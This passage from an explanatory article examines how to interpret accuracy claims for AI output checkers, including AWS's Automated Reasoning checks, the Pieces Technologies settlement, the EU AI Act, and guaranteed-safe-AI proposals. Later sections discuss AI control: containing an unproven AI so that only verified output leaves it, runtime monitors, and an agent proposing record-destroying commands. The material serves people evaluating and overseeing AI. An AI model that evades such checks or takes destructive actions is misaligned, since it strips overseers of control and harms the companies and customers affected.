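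Better candidates are small programs with precisely defined jobs. A solver can output a proof for a much simpler program to check. Rushby cites the core of the proof assistant HOL Light, which has only about 400 lines of code and was proved sound using a stronger version of HOL Light. Ordinary code could also replace the translator in places, for example if customers choose "denied boarding" from a menu instead of describing what happened.

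The rules in a policy model are harder to call perfect, even after experts have vetted them. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification was wrong for that situation. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a rule and the real world varies from case to case, so engineers should measure it as a reliability.

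The translator and the proof checker work in sequence, and a mistake by either can cause a false approval, so their error probabilities add. Multiplying the translator's error rate by the proof checker's probability of imperfection would require a second channel that can block a wrong answer by itself.

Suppose an airline's chatbot can issue refunds. A few lines of code could look up what the customer paid and block any larger refund, even if the chatbot and its checker approved it. If the checker wrongly approves an excessive refund in 0.6% of requests, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the code is flawed, excessive refunds get through in at most 6 requests per million, plus an allowance for problems that affect both checks, such as a wrong price in the booking record. The code would not stop a refund of the right size from going to the wrong person.

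### Chains of approved steps

An AI agent may need many steps to complete a task, with a checker approving each one. If each approved step independently has a 94.4% chance of being correct (the precision in the main Amazon test), the probability that 20 approved steps are all correct is 0.944²⁰, or about 32%. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as the number of steps grows.

| Chance that each step is correct | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
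|---|---|---|---|
| 94.4% | 75% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Using the 99.4% soundness rate in this calculation would give 89% for 20 steps, which is far too high because that rate also counts the answers the checker refused.

Shared causes of error make redundant checks less useful, but they can make chains more reliable than the table suggests. If the only errors come from a faulty rule that spoils either all 20 steps or none, the whole chain is correct 94.4% of the time. If the errors are instead spread out so that every chain contains at least one, no chain is correct. The per-step figure is the same in both cases, so a buyer should ask for tests of complete chains.

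Those tests should compare the final result with the facts, because a checker can correctly approve a step that builds on an earlier mistake. If step 3 wrongly concludes that a passenger was denied boarding, step 4 may follow logically from that conclusion, and so may the 16 steps after it.

When the steps are purely logical, a solver can avoid the problem. The language model translates only the starting facts and the final conclusion, and the solver works out the steps in between. A sound solver adds no errors however many steps it takes, so the result depends on one translation instead of 20.

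## Read the seller's wording and the law on accuracy claims

Most buyers first learn about a checker from a product page, which may give a single percentage without the counts behind it. They then interpret that percentage based on the wording around it. Regulators in Texas, Washington and Brussels have begun to pay attention to that wording.

### Amazon's wording since 2024

In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, a notice from 3 December 2024, AWS wrote that its tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy" and "definitively verify compliance" with policies that experts created. The notice contains no percentage.

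AWS introduced the percentage with the general release in August 2025, in two versions. The first is in the title of the launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The second, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", is in a shorter notice of 6 August, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In both, AWS also promises "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". AWS repeated the second version that November in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), and again, with slightly different wording, in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

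The table gives a literal reading of each phrase and the closest result from An and colleagues' main test, in the strictest setting.

| AWS's words | Literal meaning | Closest result in the later paper |
|---|---|---|
| "definitively verify compliance" | No approved answer ever breaks the policy | 10 of 179 approvals were wrong |
| "up to 99% verification accuracy" | At best, 99% of all verdicts are right | Accuracy of 42.4% |
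| "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" | At best, the checker recognises 99% of correct answers | Recall of 14.9% |
| "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations" | Someone can prove that the checker catches wrong answers | It refused 548 of 558 invalid items, a measured result |

These results don't prove that the advertising was false, because AWS may have meant a different test. AWS named neither a metric nor a test set in its launch post. An and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 12 November 2025, three months after the launch. Their main test also used unvetted policy models, whereas the December 2024 notice refers to policies created by experts.

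Still, it is hard to imagine a test on which this system would be 99% accurate in the ordinary sense. Suppose it refused every wrong answer and approved 14.9% of the correct ones. Its accuracy would reach 99% only if about 99% of the answers it received were wrong. With the 45.5% recall from the vetted airline policy, about 98% would have to be wrong. The paper's only headline figure close to 99% is its 99.4% soundness rate, so AWS may have been using "accuracy" to mean something similar, though buyers shouldn't have to guess.

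The 99% is also hard to reconcile with "provable". A proof can establish a percentage, as with Freivalds' check on matrix multiplication, but that percentage is a guaranteed minimum for every input, whereas "up to 99%" sounds like a test score. Yet AWS contrasts its product with "sampling outputs for quality" in the August notice, and attributes the assurance to "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" in the June 2026 notice. An and colleagues obtained their 99.4% by sampling outputs and comparing them with labels.

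AWS is more careful in its documentation for developers, where it explains that the accuracy of a verdict depends on how well language models translate the text into the policy's variables. Byron Cook, an Amazon vice-president and one of the paper's co-authors, uses both kinds of language in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*. He says that the product lets customers "prove correctness" and "can verify accuracy by up to 99%", but later puts "getting autoformalization right" first among the field's biggest challenges.

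### What "up to" removes

A buyer can refute "at least 99%" by measuring 97%. "Up to 99%" sets a ceiling, so a measurement of 97%, or even 60%, is consistent with it, and only a score above 99% would contradict it. If AWS's "accuracy" meant the soundness rate, the 99.4% in its own researchers' paper would technically contradict the advertised claim.

The phrase also lets a seller report the best of several results. Suppose a checker gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and its maker tries it on ten customers' policies with 20 questions each. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect score on any one policy is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the chance of at least one perfect score among the ten is about 73%. With one perfect score, the maker could truthfully advertise "up to 100% accuracy" for a checker that gets one verdict in ten wrong.

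An and colleagues write that their system "exceeds 99% soundness", which is a better claim than "up to" because a lower score would contradict it. The airline test did contradict it, scoring 96.8% before vetting, though on only 62 decisions. A buyer who sees "up to" should ask how many tests the seller ran and what the lowest score was.

### The dispute over the word "soundness"

AWS's notices call the 99% figure "accuracy", while An and colleagues call theirs "soundness". An and colleagues can reasonably defend their choice because they define the term in their introduction, publish the counts, and say only that the concept in logic "inspired" it. Other computer scientists had already used the word loosely, calling some program analysers "soundy".

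But people often quote a figure without its definition. The paper's own abstract gives the 99% figure without defining soundness, and many people read only the abstract.

The comparison with logic is also looser than it needs to be. Like logical soundness, the soundness rate is perfect when there are no false approvals, and refusing to approve a claim doesn't lower it. One minus the false approval rate also has both properties, and it fits the name better because it is calculated only from false claims, like the soundness error of an interactive proof. On Amazon's test set it is 98.2%, below the 99% target.

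An and colleagues also appeal to measuring reliability in "nines", which they describe as established practice in safety-critical systems. Whether this helps depends on what counts as an opportunity to fail. Engineers who assess a reactor's protection system often count failures per demand, so days when the system isn't needed don't improve its score. For a checker, the equivalent of a demand is a wrong answer, and this checker failed on 10 of 558. Counted that way, it has one nine rather than the two its soundness rate gives it.

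On the other side, critics can object that "sound" suggests a guarantee for each case, which a rate can't give. Readers can see from "99%" that there will be exceptions, but they may take it to mean that about 1% of approvals are wrong, rather than 5.6%. The association of "sound" with proof encourages that mistake, because in logic soundness is a property of what the system approves.

A second objection is that the word "soundness" makes a statistical translation step seem as certain as the solver. In *Divide and Translate*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the solver "sound" and attribute the difficulty to the language model that translates the problem into logic. The objection is only partly fair to Amazon's 99.4% figure. An and colleagues tested the whole chain, so the number itself accounts for translation errors.

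The objection applies much more strongly to the wording around the number. An and colleagues criticise rival methods because they "cannot provide formal guarantees", and expect their system to keep "the mathematical guarantees provided by symbolic reasoning" as language models improve. But their own guarantee also depends on correct translations.

The rate is worth publishing, but "soundness" is a poor name for it because readers could mistake it for a theorem. "About six false approvals per 1,000 requests" gives an operator the same information without that risk.

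### The Pieces Technologies case

A dispute in Texas arose over a very low error rate that a company advertised using its own definition. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for medical staff. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported that its software had produced more than a million summaries and had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%.

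The advertising that led to the dispute made claims a hundred times stronger. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These are the same number, so hospitals could not tell from the figures how "critical" differed from "severe".

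Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company their patients' data in real time. Paxton announced a settlement in a press release on 18 September 2024. The release alleges that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals" about the products' accuracy and safety, but it gives no alternative error rate. When Healthcare Dive asked Paxton's office how it had investigated, the office didn't respond.

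Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). It accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said doesn't mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations by severity.

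According to the company's description in Healthcare Dive, Pieces picks summaries at random, and a second AI system flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects any errors. If the physicians see only what the second system flags, they can't count the errors it misses. If it catches half of the severe hallucinations, for example, the true rate is twice the measured one.

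Having physicians read every sampled summary would avoid this problem but would take a lot of work. By the rule of three, a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 summaries with no severe error. At five minutes each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time physician. Pieces had enough summaries for such a test, having generated more than 5.4 million. This doesn't show that its figure was wrong, but the figure could be no more reliable than the system that did the flagging.

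Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, explains that the two sides asked a court to approve the agreement in late August 2024, and that the state gave up its claims over the advertised metrics in return for the company's promises. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* sets out the main ones:

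- If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its testing methods or the definitions of its metrics.
- It must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the products are for, and what limitations and potentially harmful uses it knows about.

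The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. It includes no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Since the case ended in a settlement, it didn't establish whether the advertised rate was true.

The first promise is the most useful for buyers of other products. "Up to 99% verification accuracy" would fail that standard on its own because it comes with no definition or method. The paper by An and colleagues would meet most of the standard. The agreement binds only Pieces, and the FTC's order requiring evidence for accuracy claims binds only Workado, but any buyer can ask a seller for the same disclosures.

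### The European duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act will require sellers to disclose the accuracy of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 15(3), the instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics".

This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), these took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates:

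| Type of high-risk system | Duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

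Article 15 doesn't specify a metric, so a seller might declare a soundness rate of 99.4% and leave out the base rate, the recall and the number of tests. A regulator could argue that such a figure isn't "relevant" by itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces an explanatory passage in which providers are urged to communicate their metrics "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", but recitals don't create duties of their own. Under Article 15, the Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so sellers may later have fewer metrics to choose from.

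An airline's refund chatbot probably isn't high-risk. The assistant in AWS's launch post could be, because it evaluates who qualifies for a mortgage and Annex III covers assessments of people's creditworthiness. Its provider would then have to declare the accuracy of the whole system, and a claim of "up to 99%" from the maker of one component would be little help with that.

### A claim that a buyer could check

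AWS could replace "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" with a statement based on An and colleagues' main test. The version below starts with the false approval rate because, unlike the soundness rate, it doesn't improve when the test contains more valid answers. The letters stand for details the seller would fill in.

> We completed this test on date D, using version V of the checker and requiring translation models A, B and C to agree. The checker approved invalid answers in 10 of 558 checks (1.8%; 95% interval 0.6% to 4.9%). It approved valid answers in 169 of 1,131 checks (14.9%; 12% to 19%). Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong (5.6%; 2% to 15%). It did not approve the answer in the other 1,510 checks, including 5 in which it failed to produce a verdict. We used 563 answers to questions about 59 policy documents and checked each answer three times. Most of the invalid answers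 were altered copies of valid ones. Language models wrote the policy rules, which nobody vetted. We calculated the intervals by treating the three checks of each answer as one test. The intervals could be too narrow because many questions share a document.

For customers to check the claim fully, AWS would also have to let them inspect the test items. If an advertisement has room for only one sentence, it could be "In our tests, the checker approved 10 of 558 invalid answers and 169 of 1,131 valid ones." A buyer can use those four numbers to calculate the soundness rate, the false approval rate, precision, recall and accuracy.

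## Decide what the percentage permits

Once a buyer has the four counts from a test, it still has to decide what to do with an approved answer. It can send the answer straight to the customer, have a person review it first, or ask for stronger evidence than a measured rate.

### Compare the cost of errors with the cost of review

The first step is to turn the rates into counts. At the rates in An and colleagues' main test, 10,000 requests a day would lead to about 1,060 approvals, about 59 of them false.

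Now suppose that a false approval costs the company $500 on average and that a person can review an answer for $4. Skipping the review saves $4 but risks $500, so it pays only if:

share of approvals that are wrong < cost of a review / cost of a false approval = 4/500 = 0.8%

This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, reviews are worth less and the threshold rises to 1%.

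The table compares a company whose traffic resembles the test set with one where only 5% of answers are invalid. It assumes the checker has the same recall and false approval rate at both companies.

| Per 10,000 requests | 33% invalid | 5% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 1,060 | 1,429 |
| False approvals | 59 | 9 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Cost of reviewing every approval | $4,240 | $5,710 |
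| Cost of false approvals without review | $29,600 | $4,480 |
| Cheaper option | Review | Skip review |

An and colleagues argue that approvals are trustworthy enough to reduce the burden of review. At these costs, that holds for the second company but not the first. Skipping review of approved answers breaks even when about 6.3% of all answers are invalid. If fewer than 0.8% are invalid, the company could skip reviews without any checker, because even an unchecked answer would cost less than $4 on average. The checker's approvals therefore change the decision only when between 0.8% and 6.3% of answers are invalid. Higher recall would widen that range. With the 45% recall from the vetted airline policy and the same false approval rate, the upper limit would be about 17%.

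Even within that range, the savings can be small. The second company saves $5,710 a day on reviews and loses $4,480 to false approvals, a net gain of about $1,230. That is only about 3% of the $40,000 it would cost to review all 10,000 answers. The checker still refuses 86% of the answers, and a person or another system has to handle those.

The gain may also not be real. Skipping review loses money if the checker approves more than 2.3% of invalid answers. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 4.9%. At the top of that interval, each unreviewed approval would cost the company about $8.50 on average, roughly twice the price of a review.

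Companies can apply different review rules to different answers. If 5.6% of approvals are wrong, skipping review saves money when an error would cost less than about $72. An airline could send approved answers about a $30 baggage fee without review and have staff read those about a $3,000 fare, provided the checker is equally reliable on both.

### When average performance is enough

This calculation treats a hundred errors of $500 as equivalent to one error of $50,000. That is reasonable if the company can absorb either loss. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examines this condition in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

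He argues that developers then don't need to anticipate every strange input. When the inputs change, the system may do badly until its developers train it on the new cases. Since each decision matters little, the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm in total.

Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total loss, compared with one that does what people want, should grow no faster than:

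ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision then shrinks as ρk/√T, so it falls tenfold when the number of decisions, T, rises a hundredfold. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but has no proof.

The product ρk is useful for planning even without the rest of the formula, because it shows how much damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. At the company with 1,429 approvals a day, a bad update that made every approval wrong would cost about $5 million if nobody noticed for a week, but about $700,000 if someone noticed within a day.

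The argument applies only if people find the checker's false approvals and fix the rules or translations behind them, because a checker doesn't correct itself. Christiano warns that even low-stakes decisions can add up, in many small steps, to serious harm if people can't understand what the system is doing. For example, if a chatbot wrongly refuses a few refunds every day, the errors may go unnoticed because customers who believe the refusal don't complain.

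The argument fails when a single decision can cause a disaster. Retraining comes too late to prevent the disaster, and good decisions elsewhere don't compensate for it. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 commands a year that would destroy a company's records, and a checker approves 1.8% of such commands. If the checker's errors are independent, it has an 84% chance of approving at least one within the year.

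If a false approval would cost $50 million, skipping a $4 review saves money only if fewer than 1 in 12.5 million approvals is wrong. Showing that the error rate is this low would take about 37 million approvals without an error, by the rule of three.

Limiting the damage from an error is sometimes easier than improving the checker. A company can hold large refunds for a day before paying them, or have its agent move files to a folder that keeps them for a month instead of deleting them immediately. An error then causes a delay or takes some staff time to fix, and an average rate becomes informative again.

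### Guaranteed safe AI

Some decisions can't be made reversible, and for these a group of AI researchers has proposed replacing test scores with guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
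- A verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The evidence can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of a proof of perfect safety. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Their scale puts one-off tests at level 1 and standardised tests at level 2. At level 9, the verifier gives a "sound bound on the probability of failure", so the true probability is never higher than the stated one. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough for safety-critical uses.

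By this ranking, a measured soundness rate of 99.4% belongs at level 1 or 2. It implies an error rate of 0.6%, but the confidence interval shows that the true rate could be higher. If a level 9 verifier reported 0.6%, the true rate could not be higher, as long as the verifier's world model was right.

That condition matters a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of a system that someone has proved safe for n steps. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the system is really safe with a probability of at least:

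(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, a proof of perfect safety becomes a guarantee of about 90%. For a model of customers or hospitals, the value of ε would probably come from data and expert judgement. The safety specification can also be wrong, just as a policy model can misstate a refund policy.

One way to handle an uncertain world model is to use many at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies a system that assigns probabilities to a range of theories about the world, updates them as data arrive, and estimates the probability of harm under those theories. But the approach assumes that the true theory is in that range.

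Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the program had no internal bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

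Biology is harder still. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He concludes that nobody will soon prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar objection, calling the necessary science "wildly past the state of the art". The speaker welcomes AI-written software with proofs but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

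A reader of Dickson's essay replied that he had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make listed pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating a human body. The reply is fair, but it narrows the guarantee, since a new pathogen wouldn't be on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan.

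For now, the critics are right about the most ambitious version. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

The proposal's supporters have since concentrated on narrower goals. Dalrymple ran a programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that the programme no longer needed to fund specialised ones. Nora Ammann, who now leads the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million intended for specialised models went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. She also writes that timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers"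 has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where formally verified software had already withstood expert attackers in an earlier American programme, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

Dalrymple now describes the aim as getting useful work from an AI that nobody has proved safe. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he compares such an AI to uranium in a containment vessel. The AI writes software and a proof that the software meets certain criteria, and only the proven software leaves the container. Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries show that AI can now do this kind of work on real code. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that formal verification will secure many vulnerable components but won't remove all risk.

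### A proof with every answer

The same idea can work for individual answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train language models to give an answer with a proof that a simple program can check. The method builds on interactive proofs, which Goldwasser helped to introduce. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

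Two numbers describe such a system:

- The soundness error, s, limits the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question and however dishonest the prover.
- The verifiability, β, is the chance that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn at random from a particular mix of questions.

The model must then be right on at least β − s of questions from that mix. Because β is an average over the mix, the model may prove fewer of its answers if customers start asking different questions, but s is not an average and stays the same.

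This also removes most of the danger of rewriting answers until they pass. If the verifier makes fresh random choices each time, the chance that it accepts any of N wrong attempts is at most N × s. When s is zero, a model can try a million times without getting a wrong answer accepted.

Amit and colleagues tested the method on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000, which is the largest number that divides both. The model supplies its answer y for the numbers a and b, along with two more whole numbers, u and v. A verifier can then check that:

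1. y divides both a and b.
2. u × a + v × b = y.

Any number that divides both a and b also divides u × a + v × b, which equals y, so no common divisor can be larger than y, and the soundness error is zero. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and u = −1 and v = 3 prove it because −84 + 90 = 6. If a model outputs 3, no proof can pass, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

The researchers trained a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

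| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was right most often, but its users can't tell which 2 answers in 1,000 are wrong. With the last method, everything the verifier accepts is right, but it rejects 40 answers in 1,000, about 26 of which are correct. Losing those correct answers is worthwhile when a calculation must not be wrong.

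The method needs a formal specification because someone has to write the verifier by hand and prove that it accepts only correct answers, which requires an exact definition of "correct". Such a definition exists for the greatest common divisor but not for "consistent with the airline's refund policy". A company could define the latter as "follows from our policy model", and a solver could then provide a proof for each answer. But the proof wouldn't show that the language models had translated the policy and the answer correctly.

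A company can get more from this approach by using it for the parts of a task that have an exact definition, such as calculating a refund from the fare, delay and ticket type in its booking system. Amit and colleagues' method also requires a separately trained model for each task, so it suits a few important calculations better than a general chatbot.

### Certified answers and accurate answers

Requiring a certificate can reduce accuracy. *Prove What You Can* compares two ways of deciding whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain, given premises in English. One translates the whole problem into logic and gives it to a theorem prover, which certifies every "true" or "false" it proves. The other is the hybrid system described earlier, in which a language model proposes a verdict and a chain of steps, and the prover checks each step separately.

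If the language model's verdict is "true" or "false", the hybrid system returns it without needing a proof of the conclusion. If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question using the premises and the proven steps. The table shows average accuracy with five language models.

| Benchmark | Whole problem in logic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA | 71.5% | 78.8% |
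| ProofWriter | 97.2% | 96.8% |

The hybrid system is clearly more accurate on the two harder benchmarks, but most of its "true" and "false" answers have no certificate. About 2,500 of them came from the language model alone, while the prover settled only 378 cases. The paper recommends whole-problem translation to users who need a certificate and the hybrid system to those who need accuracy. A company could use both, acting automatically on certified answers and showing the others to staff as suggestions.

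Of the 378 answers that the prover settled with a certificate, 52 were wrong, and 41 of those came from translations that contradicted themselves. The "Impossible" finding in Automated Reasoning checks is meant to catch such contradictions.

A language model's final verdict can be wrong even when every step is proven. On ProverQA, the model's verdict was right only 65.3% of the time when the prover had confirmed every step. Often the model had reasoned correctly but stopped too early and answered "uncertain". A buyer who asks for certificates should therefore make sure they cover the conclusion.

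### Terms for acceptance and monitoring

When a rate is enough for a decision, the buyer can write the cost threshold into the contract. The two sides first agree on the measure, here the share of approvals that are wrong on the buyer's own traffic. If the threshold is 0.8%, the buyer could keep reviewing every approval until 375 randomly chosen ones in a row contain no errors. By the rule of three, that result supports the claim that the error rate is below 0.8%, at 95% confidence.

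However, a checker that is wrong in only 0.1% of its approvals would fail this test about three times in ten. If the buyer reviews about 970 approvals instead, at a cost of about $3,900, they can allow up to three errors at the same confidence, and the same checker would pass 98% of the time. A checker with an error rate of 0.6%, just below break-even, would still fail about five times in six. Using it might save a little money, but the buyer would need a much larger test to be confident of that.

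After acceptance, the company still needs to audit a random sample of the approvals it no longer reviews. Suppose that it audits 300 a week, at a cost of $1,200, and goes back to reviewing everything if three or more are wrong. The chance that this happens in any one week depends on the true error rate:

| Share of approvals that are wrong | Chance of stopping in a given week |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
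| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 94% |

The audit catches a serious decline quickly and rarely interrupts a good checker. It detects a small rise above 0.8% more slowly, but a small rise costs less. At 1,429 approvals a day, a 2% error rate would cost about $100,000 a week, so the company should spread the audits over the week and stop as soon as it finds the third error.

An error count gives every error the same weight, so the contract also needs a rule for severe ones. A single false approval that could have caused a very large loss should stop automatic approval for that type of request until someone finds the cause.

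Some signs that a new test is needed can be found without auditors. The seller should have to announce any change to its models, prompts or thresholds in advance, and keep the old version running until the buyer has tested the new one. The buyer can also watch the share of answers that the checker approves. With 10,000 similar requests a day, chance would rarely move the daily number of approvals by more than about 100. If that number jumps from 1,400 to 2,000, the questions, the chatbot or the checker has probably changed, and the old error rate may no longer apply.

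Software can also check the assumptions behind an approval while the system is running. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) recommends such monitoring to complement guarantees obtained in advance. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors test whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. A refund checker could have a much simpler monitor that compares the current policy document with the version used to build the policy model. If the policy has changed but the rules haven't, the monitor sends every answer to a person. This would catch many outdated rules on the first day, whereas a random audit might take weeks to find one that affects few customers.
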